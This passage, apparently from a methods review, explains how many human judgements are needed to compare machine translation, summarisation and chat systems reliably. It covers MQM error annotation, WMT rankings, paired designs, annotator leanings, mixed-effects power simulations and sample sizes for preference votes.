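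The method combines this test with a sorting algorithm to avoid comparing every pair of models. On votes from the public site LMArena, it ranked 46 models using 9.7 per cent of the data. Its ranking agreed with 61.0 per cent of the preferences, compared with 62.6 per cent for a standard ranking from all the votes and 50 per cent for a random order. Choosing informative prompts contributed little to the saving, as the best way of choosing them needed fewer votes than random choice in only 57 to 59 per cent of trials.

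All these designs need someone to process the scores while annotators are still working. That can be difficult, because research teams usually run a human evaluation all at once or outsource it, as *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) points out. The annotation tool *Pearmut* (2026) supports dynamic assignment but hides the current ranking behind a button so that nobody makes an unplanned decision halfway through a campaign.

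Close contests need many votes under any stopping rule. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, says that two similar models may need almost the full test. For the betting method without prompt selection, the expected number of votes is roughly ln(20) divided by the average increase per vote in the logarithm of the stake. If A wins 60 per cent of votes, that is 2.996 / (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8) ≈ 150 votes. If A wins 51 per cent and the bettor adjusts the bets to match, it is 2.996 / (0.51 ln 1.02 + 0.49 ln 0.98) ≈ 15,000.

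## Professional translators marking errors: fewer judgements, better arranged

A stopping rule reduces the number of judgements needed, but it doesn't correct for annotators who prefer the worse translation. One remedy is to have professional translators mark errors instead of giving an overall impression. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) did this for the WMT 2020 contest in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using a procedure called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

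An MQM annotator reads the source and the translation in the context of the whole document, highlights each error, and assigns it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. A major error is a real mistake of translation or grammar and adds 5 points to the segment's score. A minor error is a small imperfection and adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A neutral mark records a personal opinion and adds nothing. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. A segment with one major mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

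Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 as the best compromise between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

### Two rankings of the same translations

The study covered 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments. Each segment had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Three professionals from a pool of six scored each translation by marking its errors. Crowd workers and a separate pool of six professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors.

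Comparing the published system scores with the MQM ranking gives these values of Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders:

| Annotators and scale | English–German pairs in the same order | Chinese–English pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 annotators, 0–100 | 29 of 45 (τ = 0.29) | 18 of 36 (τ = 0) |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 (τ = 0.82) | 27 of 45 (τ = 0.20) |
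| Professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 (τ = 0.96) | 44 of 45, one tie (τ = 0.98) |

(The WMT row uses scores that the organisers standardised for each annotator. One Chinese–English human translation has no WMT score, which leaves 36 pairs.)

Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between WMT and MQM for English–German and a negative one for Chinese–English. The size of the negative correlation depends on the measure. With WMT's raw scores, only 9 of the 36 Chinese–English pairs are in the same order as under MQM, so τ = (9 − 27)/36 = −0.5. Much of the disagreement comes from one human translation that the crowd placed last and the professionals placed ahead of every machine. Without that translation, τ is 0.29 for the standardised scores and −0.36 for the raw scores.

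The two pools of professionals agreed almost perfectly even though they used different procedures, so who annotates seems to matter more than which scale they use. The task also matters. The WMT crowd for Chinese–English compared each output with a reference translation without seeing the source, while the crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale saw the source and did well for English–German. Some of the crowd's disagreement is also noise, because each segment had at most about one crowd rating and three professional ratings.

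Noise can't explain the human translation's last place. It scored 74.80 in WMT's raw scores, against 77.96 for DeepMind's system. WMT had about 0.86 × 2,000 = 1,720 ratings per system, so with the 2019 crowd's standard deviation, the standard error of a difference is 28.81 × √(2/1,720) = 0.98 points. The gap of 3.16 points is 3.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant. The professionals reversed the order, giving the human translation 3.62 error points per segment and DeepMind's system 5.41. If the professionals are right, collecting four times as many crowd ratings would double the number of standard errors without correcting the crowd's ranking.

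In the 2020 data, almost all automatic metrics correlated better with MQM than the WMT human scores did. This casts doubt on comparisons that use crowd scores as the truth, such as Wei and Jia's estimate that BERTScore was worth 600 judgements.

### What 951 and 3,720 ratings achieve

Professionals cost more than crowd workers, so Freitag and colleagues estimated how few of their ratings would suffice. They simulated smaller studies from the full MQM data, with one rating per segment, and compared each simulated ranking with the full one. Reaching an expected τ of 0.9 required 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The second number exceeds the size of the Chinese–English test set, which was possible because the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution fitted to the real ones.

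These numbers are far smaller than the 21,600 crowd judgements needed to detect a one-point difference, but they are for a different goal. An expected τ of 0.9 is an average over all pairs, and most pairs are easy to rank. Ten translations form 45 pairs, and the expected τ is 0.9 when an average of 2.25 pairs are reversed (1 − 2 × 2.25/45 = 0.9). Nearly all of those reversals will be between systems that are almost tied.

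The published scores give a rough idea of how little 3,720 ratings say about a close pair. Suppose every difference between two translations has the same standard error, s. Two translations whose MQM scores differ by d then swap places with probability Φ(−d/s). Adding these probabilities over the 45 Chinese–English pairs gives about 2.25 reversals when s is 0.11 points. The best two machine systems, VolcTrans and WeChat, differ by 5.13 − 5.03 = 0.10 points. With 3,720 ratings each, the better one would lead in Φ(0.10/0.11) = 82 per cent of studies, but only about 15 per cent would find a significant difference. Power 0.80 would take 3,720 × (2.802 × 0.11/0.10)² ≈ 35,300 ratings per system. (If the simulated rankings covered only the eight machine systems, s would be about 0.075 and the count about 16,400.)

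The accuracy of the scores depended on how the ratings were spread across documents as well as on their number. With 900 ratings per system, the scores were most accurate when annotators rated only three consecutive sentences from each of 300 documents. Sentences in the same document tend to be similar in quality, so rating a tenth sentence from one document adds less information than rating the first sentence of a new one. With only one sentence per document, annotators would have to read a new context for every rating.

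### Scoring both systems on the same inputs

Freitag and colleagues also found that comparisons became more accurate when annotators rated the same sentences for every system. The sample-size formula can take this into account. Let X and Y be two systems' scores on one input, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. An input that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other, so ρ is normally positive. The variance of the difference is

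Var(X − Y) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1−ρ)

The mean difference over n inputs then has a standard error of σ√(2(1−ρ)/n), where independent samples would give σ√(2/n). The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives

n = 2σ²(1−ρ)(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

Here n is the number of inputs, each with one judgement per system. At ρ = 0.5, the number of judgements needed halves. With σ = 20, δ = 2 and power 0.80, it falls from 1,570 per system to 785.

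ρ depends on what the two scores have in common. Zouhar and colleagues, in their work on dynamic sampling, treat a score as the sum of the system's quality, the input's difficulty and independent noise. If difficulty has variance σ_d² and noise has variance σ_ε², then ρ = σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ_ε²). When different annotators score the two systems, ρ can't exceed the share of variance that comes from segment quality. For the 2019 crowd, that limit is 371.2/830.0 = 0.447. When one annotator scores both systems, that annotator's harshness also affects both scores, and ρ can rise above the limit.

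Pairing helps most in ablation studies. Two versions of one system often produce nearly the same translation, so their scores may be highly correlated. With σ = 20 and power 0.80, detecting a difference of half a point takes 25,120 judgements per system if the samples are independent. With paired scores and ρ = 0.9, it takes 2,512 inputs.

A pilot can estimate ρ, but not δ. For roughly normal scores, the standard error of a correlation is about (1−ρ²)/√n, where n is the number of inputs in the pilot. With 100 inputs and a true ρ of 0.5, that is 0.075. An error of that size changes 1−ρ, and therefore the sample size required for the final study, by 15 per cent. The smaller sample is enough only if the final test is paired.

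### One rater for every version of a text

Professional annotators differ a good deal in severity. In the Chinese–English MQM data, the most lenient of the six gave an average of 3.50 error points per segment and the harshest gave 6.27. They rated different documents, which may explain part of the gap, but it is more than three times the 0.82-point difference between the best and worst machine systems. A study that sent one system's outputs mainly to the harshest annotator could easily rank that system last.

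Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested ways to prevent this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected MQM ratings of 15 German translations of 1,315 English segments and 13 Chinese translations of 2,037 English segments, all from the 2022 contest. Three professionals rated every translated segment, giving 138,618 ratings in total. The researchers could then simulate many smaller studies with different designs by choosing one or two of the three ratings for each document.

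Stable ranking probability measures how often a repeat of a study would bear out its findings. Suppose two simulated studies have the same design, and the first finds that A is significantly better than B and C significantly better than D. The second passes only if it also scores A above B and C above D, though these differences need not be significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs of studies that pass. This is a strict standard. If the first study found 60 significant differences, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of holding up, all 60 would hold up in only about 55 per cent of repeats (0.99⁶⁰).

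Riley and colleagues preferred this measure to the average τ because easy pairs dominate the average. However, a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically, so a design could score well because it has little power. This probably made little difference here, as many of the systems were so far apart that almost every simulated study separated them, and about a dozen other measures supported the same recommendations.

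The largest gain came from giving all systems' outputs for a document to the same annotator. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning outputs freely. A weaker rule, where each annotator rates the same number of outputs from every system but from different documents, gave much of the benefit. Both rules cancel out an annotator's general harshness, but only the stronger one also cancels out their reaction to a particular text, such as a dislike of informal style in news.

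With a fixed budget, rating each output once on n documents consistently gave more stable results than rating each output twice on n/2 documents. The formula for ratings per text led to the same recommendation for summaries, and here that recommendation also holds for experts whose severity varies a lot.

English–German rankings were more stable when every annotator did an equal share of the work, while English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few annotators did nearly all of it. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators. Any two English–Chinese annotators agreed well on the overall ranking (τ = 0.85, against 0.69 for English–German) but poorly on single documents (0.29, against 0.40). Given enough documents, each would reach much the same ranking, so splitting the work only added noise.

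Part of the English–Chinese result may be an artefact of how the annotators were grouped. The six annotators worked in two fixed groups of three, each with its own half of the documents. If one person per group does all the work, only 3 × 3 = 9 studies of a given set of documents are possible, so about one comparison in nine is between two identical studies. Riley and colleagues still recommend giving annotators equal shares of the work, along with training to make their judgements more alike. Equal shares are also safer when nobody knows how well the annotators agree, because they prevent one person's tastes from determining the ranking.

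Researchers who have already collected badly arranged ratings can partly compensate by subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation. This made rankings more stable, especially when different annotators had rated different systems' outputs. In well-arranged studies the improvement was often small.

### What WMT pays for now

WMT now uses professional or otherwise vetted annotators, but its samples are much smaller than when it used crowd workers. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports MQM scores for two language pairs and 0–100 scores from error span annotation (ESA), which has no error categories, for the other 14. Each system received 326 to 450 ESA annotations. A segment is now usually a paragraph of about 100 words rather than a sentence, so each annotation covers more text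 than a crowd score did.

The time per segment ranged from 23 seconds for English–Ukrainian to 101 seconds for English–Italian. Annotating one system took between about 2.5 hours (398 segments × 23.0 s) and 12 hours (430 segments × 100.7 s). All 14 language pairs together took roughly 2,100 hours, for about 105,900 annotations at an average of 71.6 seconds each. Neither speed nor the number of errors marked predicted how well the annotators agreed.

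Every segment had two ESA annotations, which makes the ranking somewhat less precise than using the second annotation on a new segment would. But the second annotation lets the organisers measure agreement between annotators and gives developers of automatic metrics better scores for single segments. To make better use of the budget, the organisers annotated only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, because nearly identical translations give little evidence of which system is better.

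In 4 of the 16 language pairs, the leaders tied for first place because the differences between them were not significant. Four systems within 0.7 points tied for English–Italian, and three within 0.8 points tied for English–Ukrainian. For English–Japanese, a human translation won outright, but several machine systems tied for second. The best machine system was therefore unclear in 5 of the 16 pairs.

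Even a clear winner can have a very small lead in average score. For English–Chinese, Algharb alone ranks first with 88.4 points, but Shy-hunyuan-MT has 88.2. With 396 annotations, a gap of 0.2 points would be significant in a paired t-test only if the standard deviation of the paired differences were at most about 0.2 × √396/1.96 = 2.0 points. That is implausibly small when two professionals scoring the same translation typically differ by 17 to 20 points. WMT uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size instead of averaging them. A system that is slightly better on most segments and much worse on a few can win this test with almost no lead in average score. These results therefore don't show that 400 annotations are enough to detect a 0.2-point difference in average score.

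The 2026 contest followed the advice on single ratings more closely. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released data contain 102,060 annotation items from 23 campaigns, and only 19.2 per cent of segment–system pairs have more than one annotation.

Contrastive evaluation, which WMT announced for that contest, extends pairing by putting several translations on one screen. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found one reason why this should help. When two translations of the same text share an error, an annotator who marks it in only one records a false difference between them. For these shared errors, professionals who saw one translation at a time marked the same words in both only 27 per cent of the time for Chinese–English and 45 per cent for English–German. When they saw the two side by side, the figures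 rose to 68 and 79 per cent.

In the contrastive ESA trial by Zouhar and colleagues, with three translations per screen, the scores of two translations differed by 12.9 points on average if they shared a screen and by 17.8 if they didn't. If the standard deviation of the differences shrinks in the same proportion and the true gap between systems stays the same, the paired formula needs only (12.9/17.8)² = 53 per cent as many inputs. But the gap might shrink too, if annotators play down real differences between translations on the same screen. Sharing a screen with a strong translation also lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, so the organisers need to shuffle which systems appear together.

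Arranging judgements better does not make the annotators more accurate. For English–Serbian in 2025, a researcher with translation experience checked the official annotations and found that annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Some had also penalised translations heavily just for using the Latin alphabet. After re-annotating 40 documents, the researcher concluded that the official results may have overrated two of the leading systems.

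*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA annotations with those from a new protocol, RATE. RATE's annotators found 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators found only 21 per cent of the errors marked under RATE. A second set of ESA annotations included 52 per cent of the RATE errors, so much of WMT's shortfall seems to come from the annotators or their instructions rather than from ESA itself. Some of the extra errors marked under RATE may be matters of taste.

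Missed errors raise the number of ratings needed, even if annotators miss them equally often in every system. Suppose annotators catch a random share s of the errors, all errors count the same, and errors fall independently across segments. Then the gap between two systems, δ, and the variance of their scores, σ², are both proportional to s. The number of ratings needed, n, depends on σ²/δ², so it varies as s/s² = 1/s. Annotators who catch 21 per cent of the errors would need 52/21 ≈ 2.5 times as many segments as those who catch 52 per cent. The factor is smaller if some segments are much harder than others, because more careful reading does not reduce the variance caused by differences in difficulty.

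## Small panels of annotators on rating scales: when judgements are not independent

Most evaluations are far smaller than a WMT contest. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing, and found 97 experiments with human judges. Of the 51 that used rating scales, 69 per cent had 100 texts or fewer, and only 18 per cent had more than 200. In 57 per cent, each text received three ratings. Three was also the most common number of annotators per experiment, so in many cases the same three people probably rated every text.

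Readers often can't check whether the judgements were independent. In 34 per cent of the rating-scale experiments, the paper didn't report how many ratings each text received, and in 28 per cent it didn't report how many annotators took part. Only 24 per cent of all 97 experiments came with a significance test, but 63 per cent had the best result marked in bold or with a star.

The sample-size formula has no term for the number of annotators, so 300 judgements count the same whether three people made them or 300. That is safe only if annotators don't differ in which system they tend to prefer.

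### Simulating a study before running it

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which can include annotators as well as texts. The researcher

1. writes down a process that generates artificial scores, given the number of texts, the true difference between the systems and every source of variance;
2. chooses the significance test that the real study will use;
3. generates thousands of artificial studies and runs the test on each;
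4. counts the studies in which the result is significant and the better system is ahead. Their share is the power.

For votes between two dialogue systems, a weighted coin is enough to generate the data. For ratings, Card and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model. Psychologists use such models when a sample of people respond to a sample of things, for instance when a memory researcher wants a finding to hold for other participants and also for other words. The score that annotator w gives to text i is

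Y = β₀ + W₀ + I₀ + (β₁ + W₁ + I₁)X + e

X is 0 for the baseline system and 1 for the new one. The fixed effects are β₀, the baseline's average score, and β₁, the true difference, δ. The W and I terms are random effects, which average zero but vary between annotators (W) or texts (I). W₀ is the annotator's general generosity, and W₁ is their personal leaning towards the new system. I₀ is how easy the text is, and I₁ is how much better than usual the new system does on it. The remaining noise is e.

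A simulation therefore needs seven numbers, the two fixed effects and five standard deviations. Card and colleagues estimated them from six datasets, one of them from WMT 2019, and put together two typical settings on a 0–1 scale:

| Standard deviation of | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' generosity (W₀) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Annotators' leanings (W₁) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Ease of texts (I₀) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
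| The new system's advantage across texts (I₁) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Remaining noise (e) | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Most of the datasets resembled the high-variance setting, where three annotators and 100 texts gave enough power only if the true difference was about 0.2 or more (0.8 points on a five-point scale). Even with low variance, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 texts required at least ten ratings per text.

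A short calculation gives nearly the same answers. In these simulations, every annotator scores both systems on every text, so generosity and ease cancel out of the difference. Leanings do not cancel, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain for experiments of this kind. With m annotators and n texts, the observed difference has variance

σ_W²/m + σ_I²/n + 2σ_e²/(mn)

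where σ_W, σ_I and σ_e are the standard deviations of W₁, I₁ and e. For three annotators, 100 texts and high variance, that is 0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300 = 0.00468. The standard error is 0.068, and the minimum detectable difference at power 0.80 is 2.802 × 0.0684 = 0.19. With low variance, the power to detect a difference of 0.05 is 0.39 with three annotators and 0.73 with ten.

In the high-variance case, the three annotators' individual leanings account for 0.00403 of the total variance of 0.00468, or 86 per cent. Having them rate 500 texts instead of 100 lowers the minimum detectable difference only from 0.19 to 0.18. Having 15 annotators rate the original 100 texts requires the same number of judgements and lowers it to 0.09.

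### The error that more texts cannot remove

The same problem can be put in the 100-point terms used for translation. Let each annotator lean towards or against each system by an amount with standard deviation τ (no relation to Kendall's τ). System A's score then includes the average of m leanings, which has variance τ²/m, and so does system B's. If every annotator scores equally many outputs from each system, general harshness cancels, and the variance of the difference is

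2σ²/n + 2τ²/m

where σ covers everything else that varies between judgements. More texts shrink the first term towards zero and leave the second untouched.

With τ = 3 points and m = 10 annotators, the second term is 2 × 3²/10 = 1.8, which alone gives a standard error of 1.34 points. Even with unlimited texts, the study can't detect a true difference below 2.802 × 1.34 = 3.8 points with power 0.80. An exact calculation for so few annotators raises this limit to about 4.2 points. Detecting a one-point difference with the same power would take at least 2 × 3² × 7.85 / 1² ≈ 142 annotators. This is the usual sample-size formula, with τ in place of σ and annotators in place of judgements.

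A τ of 3 points is modest. It means that annotators' preferences for one system over the other have a standard deviation of √2 × 3 = 4.2 points, or 0.042 on a 0–1 scale, which is close to the low-variance setting. In the high-variance setting the standard deviation is 11 points, so ten annotators can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 2.802 × 11/√10 = 9.7 points.

The t-test formula gave 1,570 judgements per system for a 2-point difference with σ = 20 and power 0.80. If ten annotators with τ = 3 make those judgements, the variance of the difference is 2 × 20²/1,570 + 1.8 = 2.31 instead of 0.51. The standard error is then 1.52 points, and a test that accounts for the larger variance has a power of about 0.26. Adding more texts cannot raise the power to 0.80 unless the study has at least 36 annotators. With 71 annotators, it needs about 3,120 judgements per system, twice the number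 from the t-test formula.

Dependence between judgements can also affect the crowd counts for WMT. The WMT 2019 data that Card and colleagues used came from 176 annotators. If τ were 3 points, 21,600 judgements per system from that many annotators would give a variance of 2 × 28.81²/21,600 + 2 × 3²/176 = 0.179. The power to detect a one-point difference would then be about 0.66 rather than 0.95.

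All this assumes that the researcher wants a conclusion about annotators in general. A publisher whose single editor approves every translation needs to know only what that editor prefers, so the editor's leaning is part of what the publisher needs to measure. Researchers who report that one system is better usually mean more than that three particular people preferred it.

### False alarms from ordinary tests

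Ignoring annotators' leanings also produces false alarms. With 1,570 judgements per system from ten annotators, an ordinary t-test uses a standard error of 0.714 points, so any difference above 1.96 × 0.714 = 1.40 points counts as significant. The real standard error is 1.52, so two equal systems differ by more than 1.40 points in about 36 per cent of studies instead of the intended 5 per cent.

Steen and Markert found a similar rate in simulations based on real annotators' ratings. They fitted a mixed-effects model to crowd workers' ratings of summaries, set the differences between systems to zero and generated artificial studies with 100 texts and three ratings of each. When three annotators did all the rating, standard tests gave a significant difference in about 40 per cent of studies. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. For normal scores, a 40 per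 cent rate means that the true standard error is 1.96/0.842 = 2.33 times the assumed one. The 300 ratings per system were therefore equivalent to about 300/2.33² ≈ 55 independent ones.

Steen and Markert suggest either analysing the scores with a mixed-effects model that includes annotators' leanings or designing the study so that it splits into independent groups. In their study, they divided 100 articles into 20 blocks of five and had three annotators rate each block, with nobody working on more than one. Averaging within blocks gives 20 independent differences between any two systems, so researchers can use an ordinary significance test. They have to plan this design in advance, because annotators will work across blocks if a crowdsourcing site lets them rate as much as they like.

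Neither remedy makes up for a small panel. In Steen and Markert's simulations, power dropped sharply with only a few annotators, even when the numbers of texts and ratings stayed the same. Of the 95 summarisation studies they surveyed, only 26 gave enough detail to tell who had rated what, and nearly all of those had a small group judge every summary.

### Treating categories as numbers

A second problem with rating scales is that averaging assumes the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" is as large as the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent". *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) argues that this assumption reduces statistical power, and that Card and colleagues' estimates were therefore too optimistic.

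Their alternative, an ordinal model, assumes that annotators perceive quality on a continuous hidden scale, which cut points divide into the categories on the form. For example, a three-point scale might have cut points at −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in the perceived quality of each system. A system with an average perceived quality of 0 then gets the lowest rating 16 per cent of the time, the middle one 68 per cent and the highest 16 per cent, for a mean rating of 2.00. Raising its quality by 0.5 raises the mean rating to 2.24. For a system already at 2.0, the same improvement raises the mean rating only from 2.84 to 2.93, because most of its ratings are already at the top. The ordinal model treats the two improvements as equal.

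Howcroft and Rieser fitted such models to real evaluations and simulated 100 studies for each of many designs. The ordinal model always had more power than the linear one, especially when variance was high and differences were small. With 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Nine of the 12 differences between systems that they estimated from real data were smaller than 0.46 on the hidden scale. Unless variance was low, a study with 100 texts and three ratings of each could detect a difference of that size with power 0.80 only if it used the ordinal model.

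The estimate that the ordinal model saves half the texts may be somewhat too high. The artificial data came from an ordinal model, which favours the ordinal analysis because it makes the same assumptions. The simulated systems always differed, so the results don't show how often either model would find a difference between equal systems. Howcroft and Rieser adjusted the linear model's p-values for small samples, but the ordinal software relies on a normal approximation, so some of the ordinal model's extra power could come from a test that allows too many false positives.

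That adjustment corrects a flaw in the earlier study. Card and colleagues counted a result as significant when the test statistic passed 1.96, which is the right threshold only for a large panel. If three annotators' leanings were the only source of error, the statistic for two equal systems would pass 1.96 in either direction with probability 1 − 1.96/√(1.96² + 2) = 0.19. The correct threshold for three annotators is 4.30, so studies with panels that small are even weaker than they appeared in the simulations.

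### One rating per text or a hundred

Card and colleagues recommend larger studies, "particularly by using more workers per item". In their simulations every annotator rates every text, so adding a person always adds a rating to each text, but the benefit comes mostly from having more people. Their advice is therefore compatible with the finding that one rating per text is best for ranking systems, which holds for summaries and, as Riley and colleagues showed, for translations. In the high-variance setting, three annotators who each rate 100 texts can detect a difference of 0.19. Thirty annotators who each rate a different set of ten texts also make 300 judgements per system, and can detect a difference of 2.802 × √(0.11²/30 + 0.14²/300 + 2 × 0.26²/300) = 0.085. However, the researcher has to recruit and instruct 27 more people.

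Another group of researchers favours many ratings per text for a different reason. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between models using ratings of toxic and offensive posts. They concluded that a fixed budget can go further with as many as 100 responses per item. With mean absolute error as the measure, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to categorical answers. For each of their five datasets, a total of 1,000 responses or fewer was enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten responses per item. This result is favourable because it uses the best measure for each dataset.

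Both studies measure how closely a model's responses match the spread of human opinion on each item, rather than a mean score. If 60 per cent of people find a comment toxic, a single rating of "toxic" or "not toxic" reveals little about that split. Errors on single texts cancel out over many texts when the goal is a system's average rating, but not when the goal is to match opinion on every item.

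Mean absolute error shows why. It is the distance between a model's average response to an item and people's average response, averaged over items. As an invented example, let human responses to each comment have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a 0–1 scale. Model A's responses follow the same normal distribution, and model B's are 0.1 too high on average. The expected errors depend on the number of responses collected from people and from each model:

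| Responses per comment | Error of A | Error of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.014 |
| 25 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.077 |

With one response per comment, noise hides most of B's fault. Adding comments would make the estimate of the 0.014 gap more precise, but would not make the gap larger. For a fixed total number of responses, the standard error of the gap is roughly the same in all three rows, so collecting many responses on few comments works better. In a study of mean scores, the difference between A and B would average 0.1 in every row.

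Even within this research, the advice depends on the measure. Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which each model came closer to human opinion. For that count, collecting fewer responses on each of more items worked better, because small changes in an item's average rarely change which model is closer.

For generated text, Homan and colleagues suggest dropping the human reference responses and comparing the ratings that each system's outputs receive. Each text needs several ratings only when the question is how far readers disagree, for example how many of a chatbot's replies would offend at least a third of readers. Two chatbots with the same mean rating could differ greatly in the number of such replies.

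### Keeping track of the raters

Homan and colleagues treat responses to different items as independent, which they list as a limitation because in practice the same person rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this assumption matters. They used 107,620 social media comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch.

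They resampled these data in two ways. The simpler method draws comments at random and then draws raters separately for each comment, so it doesn't preserve which ratings came from the same person. The multi-level method draws batches, then comments within each batch, then raters for the whole batch, so a harsh rater stays harsh throughout the batch, as in real life. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget at which a slightly corrupted model was significantly worse than an ideal one.

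Keeping track of raters raised that budget from 500 to 2,500 responses for four measures, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for three others. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few budgets. The true requirement could be anywhere from 250 to 500 responses without tracking raters and from 1,000 to 2,500 with tracking, so the true factor is between 2 and 10. The target was an average p-value below 0.05, which for normally distributed scores corresponds to a power of about Φ(√2 × 1.645 − 1.645) = 0.75 in a one-sided test. A study with power 0.95 would need more responses.

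The same approach gave mixed results on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. Keeping track of raters left most budgets unchanged when the corrupted model was clearly worse, but when it was only a little worse, the budget for F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 5,000 responses to 50,000. This fits the formula for leanings, in which annotator variance matters most when the difference is small.

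Pandita and colleagues recommend more annotators per item, but their toxicity results support this only for some measures. When the measure was accuracy, one response per comment required the smallest budget, whether or not the method kept track of raters. Each comment also had only five real raters, so simulations with 20 or 40 responses per comment drew the same people repeatedly.

### Panels of three, still

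The usual panel has hardly grown since 2019. Mei and colleagues reviewed papers on long generated texts. Of those that reported the number of annotators, 32 per cent used three and 20 per cent used two. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040. Among the papers reviewed, 23 per cent omitted the number of annotators and 15 per cent omitted the sample size. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13 per cent used their own authors.

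More now depends on these panels, because researchers increasingly use human scores to check whether language models can replace human judges. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that made this check.

None of these papers used power analysis, though software for it was available. Card and colleagues published notebooks that fit the mixed-effects model to existing ratings and simulate a planned study, and Howcroft and Rieser released similar code for ordinal models. The variance formula is enough for a first estimate. If three people rate both systems' outputs for 170 texts, the median in Mei and colleagues' review, the minimum detectable difference at power 0.80 is 0.30 points on a five-point scale with low variance and 0.74 with high variance. The five best systems in SummEval were within 0.07 points of one another. If 30 people split the same number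 of ratings, with 17 texts each, the high-variance figure falls to 0.31.

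## Choosing between two outputs: sample sizes for preference votes

Annotators evaluating chat systems often pick the better of two systems' answers to the same prompt instead of scoring each answer. On the public site Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. Translation researchers once used a similar method. According to Song and colleagues, WMT annotators ranked five translations of each text from 2007 until 0–100 scores replaced the rankings.

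Preference votes don't use a rating scale, so an annotator's general harshness can't affect them. Annotators can still be biased towards one system, so the counts below apply when there are many voters, ideally casting one vote each.

### Votes needed for a given win rate

System A's win rate, p, is the probability that a random vote goes to A. If the systems are equal, p = 0.5. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, a single vote has variance p(1−p), so the planner doesn't have to estimate σ from earlier data.

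The derivation follows the one for scores. If the systems are equal, A's share of n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which puts the threshold of significance at

c = 0.5 + z₁₋α/₂ × 0.5/√n

If the true win rate is p, the observed share should exceed c with probability 1−β:

c = p − z₁₋β × √(p(1−p)/n)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = [0.5 × z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β × √(p(1−p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

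With α = 0.05 and power 0.80, distinguishing a 65 per cent win rate from 50 per cent takes (0.980 + 0.842 × 0.477)² / 0.15² ≈ 85 votes. A 55 per cent win rate takes (0.980 + 0.842 × 0.497)² / 0.05² ≈ 780 votes, and a 52 per cent win rate takes (0.980 + 0.842 × 0.4996)² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900.

When two systems are close, √(p(1−p)) is almost 0.5, and the formula shortens to n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4(p − 0.5)²). Lee uses this version. At power 0.80, the minimum detectable win rate is 0.5 + 2.802/(2√n) = 0.5 + 1.401/√n. A study with 170 votes can detect a win rate of about 61 per cent.

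Card and colleagues give an example in which 65 per cent of people prefer one dialogue system. A study with 100 people then has power above 0.80, and one with 25 has power of about 0.30. An exact test gives similar figures. With 100 votes, it requires at least 61 for one system, which happens in 83 per cent of such studies. With 25 votes, it requires at least 18, which happens in 31 per cent. Any significant result from the smaller study therefore shows a win rate of at least 72 per cent (18/25), well above the true 65 per cent.

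Many pairs of chat models differ enough that a small study can rank them. Lee examined 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In the median pair, the winner took 82 per cent of the votes, a lead that a study with 26 votes would detect with power 0.90. But in six pairs the winner took at most 60 per cent, and the median pair among those six needs about 500 votes. Close pairs were more common on a similar site for code, where they made up 41 per cent of comparisons.

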